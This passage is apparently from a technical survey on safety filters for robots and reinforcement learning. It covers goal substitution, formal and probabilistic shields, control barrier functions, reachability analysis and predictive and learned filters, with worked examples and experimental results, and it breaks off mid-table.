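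In the first test, a simulated user wanted to sort a kitchen by colour, microwave soup or serve wine at a formal dinner. For each purpose, the measures had to find the best substitute for each of five objects. SIRL picked the simulated user's favourite in 12 of the 15 cases, and the other two measures did so in nine. When the purpose was sorting by colour, both language-based measures offered a white mug in place of a red one. SIRL did better partly because it had trained on choices by the same kind of simulated user and received hand-made descriptions of each object's colour, material and function. The language-based measures usually ranked the best object among their top three, so a robot using them could do better by offering three alternatives instead of one.

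The second test used the judgements of 20 people from university laboratories. With SIRL or GPT-4o, SALT's results agreed with these judgements in 70 to 100 per cent of cases. These figures overstate how well the substitutions worked, because they count every request that SALT approved unchanged as a success. Jeong and Bajcsy also report results for just the cases in which SALT suggested an alternative. In those cases, physical distance alone usually produced poor suggestions. When the user asked for the red bowl, comparing descriptions produced an acceptable suggestion in only 2.13 per cent of cases for drinking soup and 10 per cent for sorting by colour.

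Even a perfect measure would not always help. When the request was for the red mug and the purpose was drinking soup, 35 per cent of the people wanted neither of the other objects. If any goals pass the safety test, the robot can always choose the nearest one, but it may be too far from the request to be worth pursuing. Setting a maximum distance, beyond which the robot reports that it has no good alternative, would address this more directly than improving the ranking.

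### Proposing a substitute or making it silently

SALT proposes a substitute and waits for the user to accept it. Reference governors and the running robot substitute without asking, often because there is no time to ask, as when a truck is about to tip over. Silent substitution does little harm when the result is a weaker version of the request, such as a slower run to the same place. It is more serious when the user has a reason for the request that the system has no information about. If a truck driver swerves to avoid a pedestrian, a governor that reduces the steering to prevent a rollover may keep the truck upright but cause it to hit the pedestrian.

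Asking first protects the user from a poor distance measure, because someone who wants coffee can turn down the bowl. It offers much less protection from errors in the safety estimate, because people can judge whether a brown bowl would suit them but usually can't tell whether the robot will drop it. False blocks are equally hard to spot. In the manipulation cases near the boundary, 47 per cent of the goals SALT rejected would have succeeded, but a user who is told that the robot can't lift the red bowl has little reason to doubt it.

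A system that has no time to ask before replacing a goal can still report the change. A classical governor already calculates κ at every step, so it could show an operator that the system is making only 40 per cent of the requested change. This also matters when the request comes from another program. If a planner requests position 10 and isn't told that the governor stopped at 6, it will base its next command on a position the machine hasn't reached.

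## Shields that block unsafe actions

A robot with a safe goal can still do something dangerous while pursuing it. A shield guards against this by checking each action before the robot carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the technique to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves that systems obey their specifications. The paper's shield guarantees that a learning system never breaks a given rule, even early in training, as long as the shield's model of the environment is correct. Later shields allow a small amount of risk or learn the model from data, so their guarantees are weaker.

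### Rules and models

A shield needs a safety specification, which is a rule that something bad must never happen. Any violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank never runs dry" qualifies, but "the tank eventually fills up" does not, because a tank that is still empty after an hour might fill later. Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". A standard procedure turns each rule into an automaton, which tracks only the history needed to check the rule. For a rule that an open valve must stay open for at least three seconds, the automaton counts the seconds since the valve opened.

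The shield also needs a model of the environment, which can be much simpler than the real environment as long as it includes everything that might happen there. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a system learns to run a hot-water tank with as little energy as possible. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield's model can leave this out. It needs to include the tank's capacity of 100 litres, the outflow of up to 1 litre per second, and the inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry.

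If nobody draws any water, opening the valve for three seconds could add 6 litres. The shield therefore has to stop the system from opening the valve at 94 litres, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Removing losing states

Alshiekh and colleagues find the safe actions by setting up a game between the system, which picks the actions, and the environment, which determines everything else. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does, and it is the safe set for the shield's model.

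Their example of planning ahead is a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. In each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 1, and then moves at the new speed. Whenever it moves, ice may carry it one metre further. The car falls if it reaches the edge.

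The shield's designer can find the winning region by elimination:

1. Mark every state in which the car has fallen as losing.
2. Check each remaining state. If every action could lead to a losing state, mark that state as losing too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass marks nothing new.

On the first pass, a car at speed 3 and 3 metres from the edge loses, because even if it brakes to speed 2, the ice may carry it all 3 metres to the edge. On the second pass, a car at speed 3 and 5 metres from the edge also loses, because braking could leave it 2 metres from the edge at speed 2, which the first pass marked as losing. The third pass finds no new losing states.

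| Speed | Losing distances, first pass | Losing distances, second pass | Safe distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 metres | 4 and 5 metres | 6 metres or more |
| 2 | 1 and 2 metres | none | 3 metres or more |
| 0 or 1 | none | none | 1 metre or more |

The finished shield allows an action only if all its possible results are safe states. When the car is 6 metres from the edge at speed 2, the shield blocks accelerating, which could leave the car 2 metres from the edge at speed 3. It allows the car to hold its speed, because at least 3 metres would remain. Every safe state has at least one allowed action, because step 2 removed any state without one. So if the model is right, a car that starts in a safe state always has a safe move.

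The amount of work needed to build a shield depends on the rule and the simplified model, so details that don't affect safety don't increase it. For example, the car's learning algorithm could use camera images and passenger preferences without making the cliff game any larger.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the agent must handle a list that changes from state to state. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, which makes a post-shield easier to add to a finished agent.

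A shield can choose the replacement for a blocked action in several ways. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) remove the unsafe actions and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the car's policy accelerates with probability 0.6, holds its speed with 0.3 and brakes with 0.1. If the shield blocks accelerating, the other two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. If the policy gave all its probability to blocked actions, the shield chooses among the safe ones at random. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead take the allowed action with the highest estimated value. Their learning algorithm already calculates these estimates.

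The learner should record the action that the system carried out, as Brorholt and colleagues' algorithm does. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating near a cliff and the shield brakes instead. Recording the result under "accelerate" would train the policy to treat accelerating there as harmless, and it could then drive off the cliff if someone removed the shield. Recording only the braking avoids this error, but it gives the learner no data about accelerating, so the policy may keep proposing it. A penalty for blocked proposals would discourage them, but it changes the reward, which Alshiekh and colleagues' shield doesn't require.

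### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield treats unlikely events like likely ones. If the ice carried the car an extra metre only once in a million steps, the shield would still block the same actions. Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, and it allowed only 2 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's choices.

Probabilistic shields instead estimate the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute these risks from a complete model. Heck and colleagues use Storm, and Brorholt and colleagues use PRISM.

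An absolute threshold allows every action whose risk is below a fixed value, such as 5 per cent. In some states, it may block every action. A later chapter covers this problem. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always passes. For example, it may allow up to twice the lowest achievable risk. But if the safest action has no risk, this rule allows only actions with no risk, as a classical shield does. Allowing a fixed margin above the lowest risk avoids this. Brorholt and colleagues use an absolute threshold of 5 per cent and, if no action passes, allow actions within 1 percentage point of the lowest risk.

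### How small risks add up

Suppose a robot is working beside a stairwell, where each step carries a 1 per cent chance of falling. It could walk away at any time, so the risk of taking one more step there is 1 per cent, and a threshold of 5 per cent allows it. The shield doesn't take past risks into account, so it allows the next step too. After 100 independent steps, the probability of a fall is

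1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Limiting the risk to 0.05 per cent per step would keep the total risk to about 5 per cent over 100 steps, but it would block many useful actions. Over 1,000 steps, the total could still reach about 40 per cent.

A shield needs memory to limit the total risk of failure, as an example from Heck and colleagues shows. An agent takes three steps, each of which can carry a 10 per cent risk of failure. It can avoid the risk in the first two steps but not in the last. If the limit is 20 per cent, the agent can take one of the avoidable risks, for a total of 19 per cent, but taking both would bring the total to 27.1 per cent. The shield can therefore allow the risk in the second step only if the agent avoided it in the first.

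Shields can also miss risks too far ahead. Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps their shield looked ahead in two simulated environments. In Crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. In Gravity, the agent tries to collect rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into the well. The table gives the final policy's average reward and the percentage of episodes that ended in a violation.

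| Steps ahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, the shield allowed the dangerous road until its lookahead reached the end of it. Most of the danger presumably comes late, because if it were spread evenly, the risk over the first 25 steps would already be about 12 per cent, well above the threshold. In Gravity, a longer lookahead made the agent steadily safer but eliminated almost all its reward.

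### Why no shield can be fully safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues define an ideal shield as both safe and permissive. A safe shield keeps the total risk within the limit whatever policy the agent follows. A permissive shield never interferes with a policy that already stays within the limit. Classical shields have both properties when the limit is zero. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can have both.

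The proof uses an environment with only five states. Suppose the limit on the risk of failure is 50 per cent, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to failure. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one room has a 50 per cent risk, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and heads for the bad exit. If the shield stops the agent, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the bad exit only on the left. If the shield lets the agent through, it has to block the bad exit on the right, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the bad exit only on the right. The shield can't check what the agent would have done in the other room, because it observes only the current episode.

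A shield can keep one of the properties by making an assumption about whatever it can't observe. In the three-step example, suppose the agent takes the first avoidable risk with probability one half. Its total risk will be 14.5 per cent if it avoids the second risk and 23.05 per cent if it takes it. An optimistic shield compares the lower figure with the 20 per cent limit and allows the choice. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it can let a dangerous one through. A pessimistic shield compares the higher figure with the limit and blocks the choice. It is always safe, but in Heck and colleagues' tests it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

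They therefore propose saturated shields, which are safe but can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example with two rooms, one such shield allows the bad exit on the left and always blocks it on the right. To approximate a saturated shield, their method starts with a classical shield and goes through the agent's past choices. It allows each one if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless choice allowed early can use up so much of the permitted risk that a better one has to be blocked.

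The shield can also learn new choices while the agent is running, but it has to wait until the end of each episode before allowing them. If it updated immediately, it could allow the bad exit in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would always fail.

The next table shows results for an agent that ignores safety, with total risk limited to 20 per cent. The margin shield uses a fixed margin above the lowest achievable risk. The online shield updates between episodes, and its figures come from simulated runs.

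| Environment | Risk, no shield | Actions allowed, classical | Risk, margin | Actions allowed, margin | Risk, online | Actions allowed, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 93.6% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 6.2% | 87.0% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

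The margin shield blocked nothing in two environments where the agent exceeded the limit. On the large drone map, however, it was both safer and more permissive than the online shield, so a margin can work well if it happens to suit the environment. The online shield kept the agent within the limit in every environment, but it benefits only agents that repeat themselves. When an agent on the small drone map acted at random, the online shield allowed 72.2 per cent of its actions, the same as the classical shield, probably because the same history rarely occurred twice. A version of the online shield that ignored history allowed 81.2 per cent and was still safe.

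### Robust shields and risk budgets

Heck and colleagues assume that the shield knows the exact probability of every outcome. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require only a range for each probability and guarantee safety for the worst values within those ranges. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield allows the action if

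worst-case average of the next budgets ≤ current budget.

A state in which the agent has already failed needs a budget of 1, and every other state needs a budget at least as large as the lowest risk of failure achievable from it. Suppose the current budget is 10 per cent and an action has at most a 4 per cent chance of failure. If the agent survives, its new budget b must satisfy 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × b ≤ 0.10, so b can be at most 6.25 per cent.

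These budgets also avoid the two-room problem. Before the coin toss, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right one, or the reverse. Either acceptable policy can then run unchanged, but no policy can take both bad exits. Heck and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. Here the agent must also declare how it will divide its risk.

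Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain the ranges by trying every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times. If an action never fails in 10 trials, its true failure probability could be as high as 31 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3.6 per cent. The ranges must be even wider than this, because the method requires 95 per cent confidence that all of them are right at once. The designer must also know either which outcomes are possible or the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have, because otherwise no number of trials can rule out a rare disaster.

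If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that keeps to its budgets stays within the limit. Under further assumptions, the best of these policies is close to the best safe policy, and the gap shrinks as the ranges narrow.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman. The robust shield met its safety requirement in all six, and with more samples its rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement when samples were scarce. The measurements are weaker evidence for the method than the theorem is, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes and one violation changed the measured safety rate by almost 7 percentage points.

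The robust shield's guarantee depends on samples collected before training begins. In one version of Pacman, too few samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Collecting more samples means trying dangerous actions, which does no harm in a simulator but could be unacceptable on a real machine.

### Shields that learn during training

Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has no such simulator. It knows which outcomes are possible but has to learn how likely they are as it goes. Every episode begins in the same starting state. The system estimates a range for each probability and builds a shield from the worst values in those ranges. It then trains for 1,000 episodes, updates the ranges and builds a new shield.

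Early in training, almost every action looks dangerous because the ranges are so wide. The shield can't distinguish a known risk from an untried action, so it may block the exploration that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and pick any action at random. That is about five unprotected actions in a 100-step episode, so the method can't guarantee safety during training. When they restricted these random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found an acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five environments.

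Each version ran 100 times. In Gravity, an agent without a shield earned an average reward of 30.35 but failed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and failed in 4.5 per cent. With the adaptive shield, it failed in about 4 per cent but earned only 8.27, so having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of risk. In Crossroads, the adaptive shield reduced the failure rate from 40.1 per cent to zero, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

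The adaptive shield's final policies failed in less than 5 per cent of episodes in four of the five environments. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, they failed in 8.3 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visited its first route so often that the ranges there became narrow and the route looked safe by comparison. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although routes the agent had hardly tried may have been safer. Using the best values in each range instead of the worst let the agent explore more and produced a safer policy in this task.

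Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. In an environment where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the average reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and more than doubled the failure rate. In another, where the agent has to avoid sinkholes, the same change raised the average reward from 57.05 to 78.71 but made the policy less safe. Each new shield changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

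### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, look further ahead without estimating how the environment works. Their agent chooses among options, which are behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A set of safety rules gives the probability that each single step is safe, and a network learns from experience how likely the whole option is to be safe:

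safety of option = average of [safety of this step × (q + (1 − q) × safety of the rest)],

where q is the probability that the option ends after this step. If three steps are safe with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 1, the option's safety is their product, about 0.94. The method needs no plan for emergencies, unlike model predictive shielding, which the next chapter covers. But someone has to supply the options, and each must end within a fixed number of steps. In the experiments, the safety rules were also correct and the sensors free of noise.

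The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the probability that the option is safe, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. If the agent was equally likely to choose either of two options, and their probabilities of being safe are 0.9 and 0.1, it will choose the dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the agent still has to choose one, although both are probably unsafe.

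Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding pedestrians. They ran each method ten times for 500,000 steps. On the larger map, the agent also had to avoid a military zone, and the safe route required a long detour. Only two existing methods consistently reached the goal, and both used options. One had no safety mechanism and the other penalized violations. Compared with these two, the new shield reduced violations by 87 and 83 per cent respectively when it learned during training, and it almost eliminated them when its network had been trained beforehand. The shield accounts for the improvement in safety, but the better performance on this map comes mainly from using options, since unshielded options were enough to reach the goal.

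The smaller map was a more direct test of the value of looking ahead. At each step, the agent had a 30 per cent chance of repeating its previous move, so it could fail to stop in time for a pedestrian. Nearly all the methods learned to reach the goal. Compared with a shield that checked only the next step, the option shield reduced violations by 75 per cent when it learned during training and by 98 per cent when it used a network trained in advance. The 98 per cent figure probably excludes any violations that occurred while the agent collected data for that earlier training.

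Training also took longer on this map, at 193 seconds per 100,000 steps compared with 126 for the single-step shield. On the larger map it took less time, at 156 seconds compared with 182.

The option shield's estimate still covers only the current option, so a drive to the next intersection can count as perfectly safe even if every road out of that intersection is dangerous.

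## Barrier functions, reachability and predictive filters compared with goal clipping

To avoid the dead ends that an option shield can miss, control engineers find sets of states in which a machine can stay indefinitely. Their filters restrict actions, as shields do, but they handle continuous quantities such as position and speed, where the states can't be listed one by one.

### Sets a machine never has to leave

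A set of states is forward invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set never leaves it while following the policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls a set controlled invariant if at least one policy keeps the system inside. The safe states in the cliff example from the previous chapter form a controlled invariant set, because the car always has an action that leads only to other safe states.

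As the cliff example showed, a state can break no rule and still lead unavoidably to failure. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) call such states irrecoverable in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*. A filter has to keep the machine out of these states too.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far a state is inside the safe region. It is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, the reverse of the sign convention for SALT's failure margin. The filter allows an action only if

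rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the system gets closer, and on the boundary h may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside stays inside. The standard filter, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) presents it, picks the action u that

minimizes ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

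Suppose a robot is 3 m from a wall and must stay at least 1 m away. If x is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = x − 1 = 2. Driving towards the wall at speed v makes h fall at the rate v. With α at 0.5, the condition is −v ≥ −0.5 × 2, so the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. If its controller outputs 4 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s, but it leaves an output of 0.6 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 2 m from the wall and to 0.1 m/s at 1.2 m. A robot that always drives at the limit comes within 10 cm of the 1-metre line after about 6 seconds but never crosses it.

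For a single number, this filter is the scalar clip from the first chapter with a limit that moves with the robot:

permitted speed = min(requested speed, α(x − 1)).

When a command has several components, the filter changes only what the constraint requires. If a robot limited to 1 m/s towards a wall requests 4 m/s towards it and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces only the speed towards the wall, to 1 m/s. Scaling down the whole velocity to meet the limit would also cut the speed along the wall to 0.25 m/s, which the constraint doesn't require.

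A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. At α = 2, the limit 3 m from the wall is 4 m/s, so the filter would at first allow the original request. A larger α also requires faster updates, because a computer holds each speed until it recalculates. At α = 0.5, the robot would take 2 seconds to reach the line at the current limit, so any shorter interval between updates is safe. At α = 2, the interval must be less than half a second.

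The same condition also makes the robot retreat if something pushes it over the line. At 0.8 m from the wall, h is −0.2, and the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. If a slippery floor adds up to 0.2 m/s to the robot's approach speed, the robot can get as close as 0.6 m to the wall, where the required retreat cancels the slip. A designer who needs to guarantee a distance of 1 m must therefore set the line at 1.4 m.

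### Brakes, pillars and other complications

The calculation so far assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, but many motors control acceleration. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, explains that the barrier condition works only if the action directly affects the rate of change of h. Acceleration doesn't, because at any given instant x − 1 changes at the rate −v whatever the motor does.

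Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 8 m at a speed of 4 m/s. A robot driving at that speed 3 m from the wall will hit it, even though h = x − 1 is still 2. A barrier that accounts for the stopping distance solves the problem:

h = x − 1 − v²/2.

At 3 m from the wall, this is positive only for speeds below 2 m/s. High-order control barrier functions are general methods for such cases, but finding a valid barrier for a complicated machine remains hard. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which safety and motor limits conflict, so that no action satisfies both. The next chapter covers this failure.

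A valid filter can also stop a machine from ever reaching its target. Suppose a robot drives straight at a pillar with its target directly behind it. The filter removes the forward motion, and since the request contains no sideways motion, the robot stops in front of the pillar permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and unbounded paths. These can appear even if the controller would always reach its target without the filter. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a separate guarantee of convergence and demonstrates it on a driver-assistance system that follows a planned path.

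### The largest safe set

A barrier function protects whatever safe set the designer found, which may be much smaller than necessary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest such set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the method works backwards from the unsafe states, like the elimination procedure for shields, but in continuous time. The method also provides a controller that keeps the system inside the safe set.

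As with shields, the calculation is a worst-case game, here against a disturbance, such as wind, that can respond at every instant to what the control has just done. In Bansal and colleagues' aviation example, a state is unsafe when two aircraft are within five miles of each other horizontally. One aircraft is the control and the other is the disturbance, so the safe set contains only the states from which the first can keep its distance whatever the second does.

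For the robot with limited brakes and no disturbance, the largest safe set is every state with x − 1 ≥ v²/2. It allows up to 2 m/s at 3 m from the wall, twice the limit from the first barrier function. Like SALT's value, a reachability value summarizes a whole future in one number, but SALT predicts what the robot's own policy will do, whereas reachability assumes the best possible control. A state that is safe under the best control can still lead to a crash under the robot's own policy, so a reachability filter must be able to take over.

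Filters based on the largest safe set can wait until the last moment to intervene and then brake the robot at full strength, while a barrier function slows it gradually. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two approaches by using a value function from reachability analysis as a barrier function.

The main drawback of reachability analysis is the amount of computation it needs. The usual method calculates a value at every point of a grid covering all combinations of the state variables. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six continuous variables, while its test environment has more than 40.

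Splitting a system into smaller parts helps if its structure allows it. Two three-variable grids need only 2 million points in total. Bansal and colleagues describe work that split six- and ten-variable models of a quadrotor drone this way. When an exact split is impossible, treating some variables as disturbances keeps the result safe but makes the safe set smaller.

A rough model can be enough if the filter allows for the model's errors. In another experiment that Bansal and colleagues describe, a quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, although its safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. The filter updated its model from measurements. It intervened at the edge of the safe set and whenever the measurements suggested the model might be wrong. When the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance, the filter pulled the quadrotor back.

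### Accepting an action only if a fallback exists

Predictive filters avoid mapping the whole safe set by checking only the situation the machine is in. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one that takes the desired input from any controller and decides in real time whether to apply or modify it. Model predictive shielding is a simple version that needs a fallback policy, such as braking to a standstill:

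1. Simulate the proposed action for one time step.
2. From the predicted state, simulate the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the whole simulated path is safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback.

Suppose the robot is 3 m from the wall, moving at 1.5 m/s, and its policy would keep that speed for another half second. That would bring it to 2.25 m, where its fallback of braking would stop it 1.125 m from the wall, so the shield allows the action. Another half second at the same speed would bring it to 1.5 m, and braking from there would stop it at 0.375 m, which is too close. The shield therefore applies the brakes at 2.25 m.

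If the simulation is right, the machine always has a working fallback, because the shield accepts an action only after confirming that a fallback will exist afterwards. The same reasoning applies when a reference governor holds the old command.

The check can be needlessly strict, because a machine may be safe if it continues and unsafe only if it turns back. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated hallway, where an obstacle spanning the full width repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s. The robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s, but it is safe in a side pocket or at its goal. They compare model predictive shielding with two related methods, backup CBF and gatekeeper. Backup CBF builds a barrier function from the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback path. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the robot can follow its normal policy before switching to the fallback, whereas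 model predictive shielding tests only a switch after the next time step.

| Filter | Hallway, requested actions kept | Hallway, goal reached | Highway, requested actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The robot kept retreating to the pocket with the first two filters, but with gatekeeper it hid once and then drove to the goal. On the highway, the first two filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts the normal policy in every state where model predictive shielding does.

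These are averages over only five simulated trials, and the hallway result depends on long-range prediction. The gatekeeper filter searched up to 10 seconds ahead and then simulated 12 seconds of fallback, so it may need a prediction of the obstacle's position 22 seconds ahead. With a much shorter search, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### Planning a better recovery

A different remedy is to improve what the shield does when it intervenes. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed fallback with a short planning step. If the proposed action fails the check, their planner searches for five-step sequences in which the fallback would work after every step, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. It uses the policy's learned values to estimate the reward after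 the fifth step. It carries out the first action and then starts again. If the search finds no such sequence, the shield uses the ordinary fallback.

The policy also learns from these recoveries, because its training data include a large penalty for each blocked proposal and the real result of the action that replaced it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost during recovery shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, provided it has enough time to search.

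They tested the method on 13 simulated tasks and report 76 per cent fewer interventions and 29 per cent higher returns than the next best baseline, ordinary model predictive shielding. The paper's detailed results confirm the first figure for the eight tasks with moving obstacles, where the dynamic shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average and the ordinary one about 90 times. The second figure seems to understate the gain, because the ordinary shield's total returns over all 13 tasks were 29 per cent below the dynamic shield's, which means the dynamic shield's were about 41 per cent higher.

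More than half of this gain came from two tasks with fixed obstacles, for which the results list no interventions by either shield. The eight tasks with moving obstacles are a clearer test. The dynamic shield did better in seven of them and equally well in the other. The most striking case was a goal behind two rotating walls, each with a small opening. The ordinary shield kept pushing the agent back outside, and in most runs the agent could not get past the first wall by the end of training. The dynamic shield reduced interventions from 239.8 to 24.2 per episode and raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0. In another task, with a two-wheeled robot and obstacles moving across its path, interventions fell only from 144.9 to 105.2.

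The guarantee holds only if the environment has no randomness and the model of it is perfect. Planning also took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 40 cm. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this delay considerably.

### Filters that learn what is safe

When nobody has a model, a filter can learn the value of each action from experience. Sue and colleagues train an ordinary Q-learning system on a reward that measures only safety. The agent receives between 0 and 1 for every safe step, with more for staying further from danger. If it enters an unsafe state at step t, it receives a penalty of

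1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. The penalty grows with t to cancel the discounting. With γ at 0.99, it is 100 at the start and about 273 after 100 steps, but in both cases it is worth 100 when discounted back to the start. The rewards for safe steps always add up to less than 100, so a path that must end in a crash has a negative value however late the crash comes. A fixed penalty would fade with distance, and a slow disaster could look safe.

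With exact values, the filter would carry out the task policy's action if that action's value was above zero and otherwise take the action with the highest value. Learned values contain errors, so Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter works in practice. They tested the filter on a simulated car that has to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle.

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
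|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive training | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Learned filter | 7.08 | 100% |
| Training with an adjustable safety penalty | 2.84 | 100% |
| Training with a large fixed penalty | −2.10 | 100% |

Of the three methods without violations, the filter had the highest return. However, results varied widely between runs, and Sue and colleagues chose the filter's threshold of 67.38 through a search. Much of the drop in return from 46.38 was unavoidable, because the shortest route went through the forbidden circle. The filter also worked with policies that had not trained alongside it. It prevented every violation by two other learned policies and a random policy, and a third learned policy completed 98.8 per cent of its episodes safely.

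Sue and colleagues also tried the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, and the simulator used for training had a typical error of 15 degrees. With the threshold at 90, the filter kept the limb within its limit but was very cautious. They acknowledge that the filter has no guarantee when its values are imperfect, and that it can halt the task when the task and safety conflict.

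### Constraints in plain language

Most learned filters enforce one fixed constraint. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". The filter is latent, meaning it works on a neural network's internal summary of the camera images and doesn't need a list of object positions. The summary comes from π0.5, an existing robot model that processes images and text together. A second network estimates the worst safety margin that would follow a proposed action. If the margin is too small, the filter samples other actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the original.

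The table shows results over 50 simulated scenes per task. One version of the filter used images and the other received exact object positions. For wiping, success is the share of dirt the robot removed.

| | Grabbing, collisions | Grabbing, success | Wiping, collisions | Wiping, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
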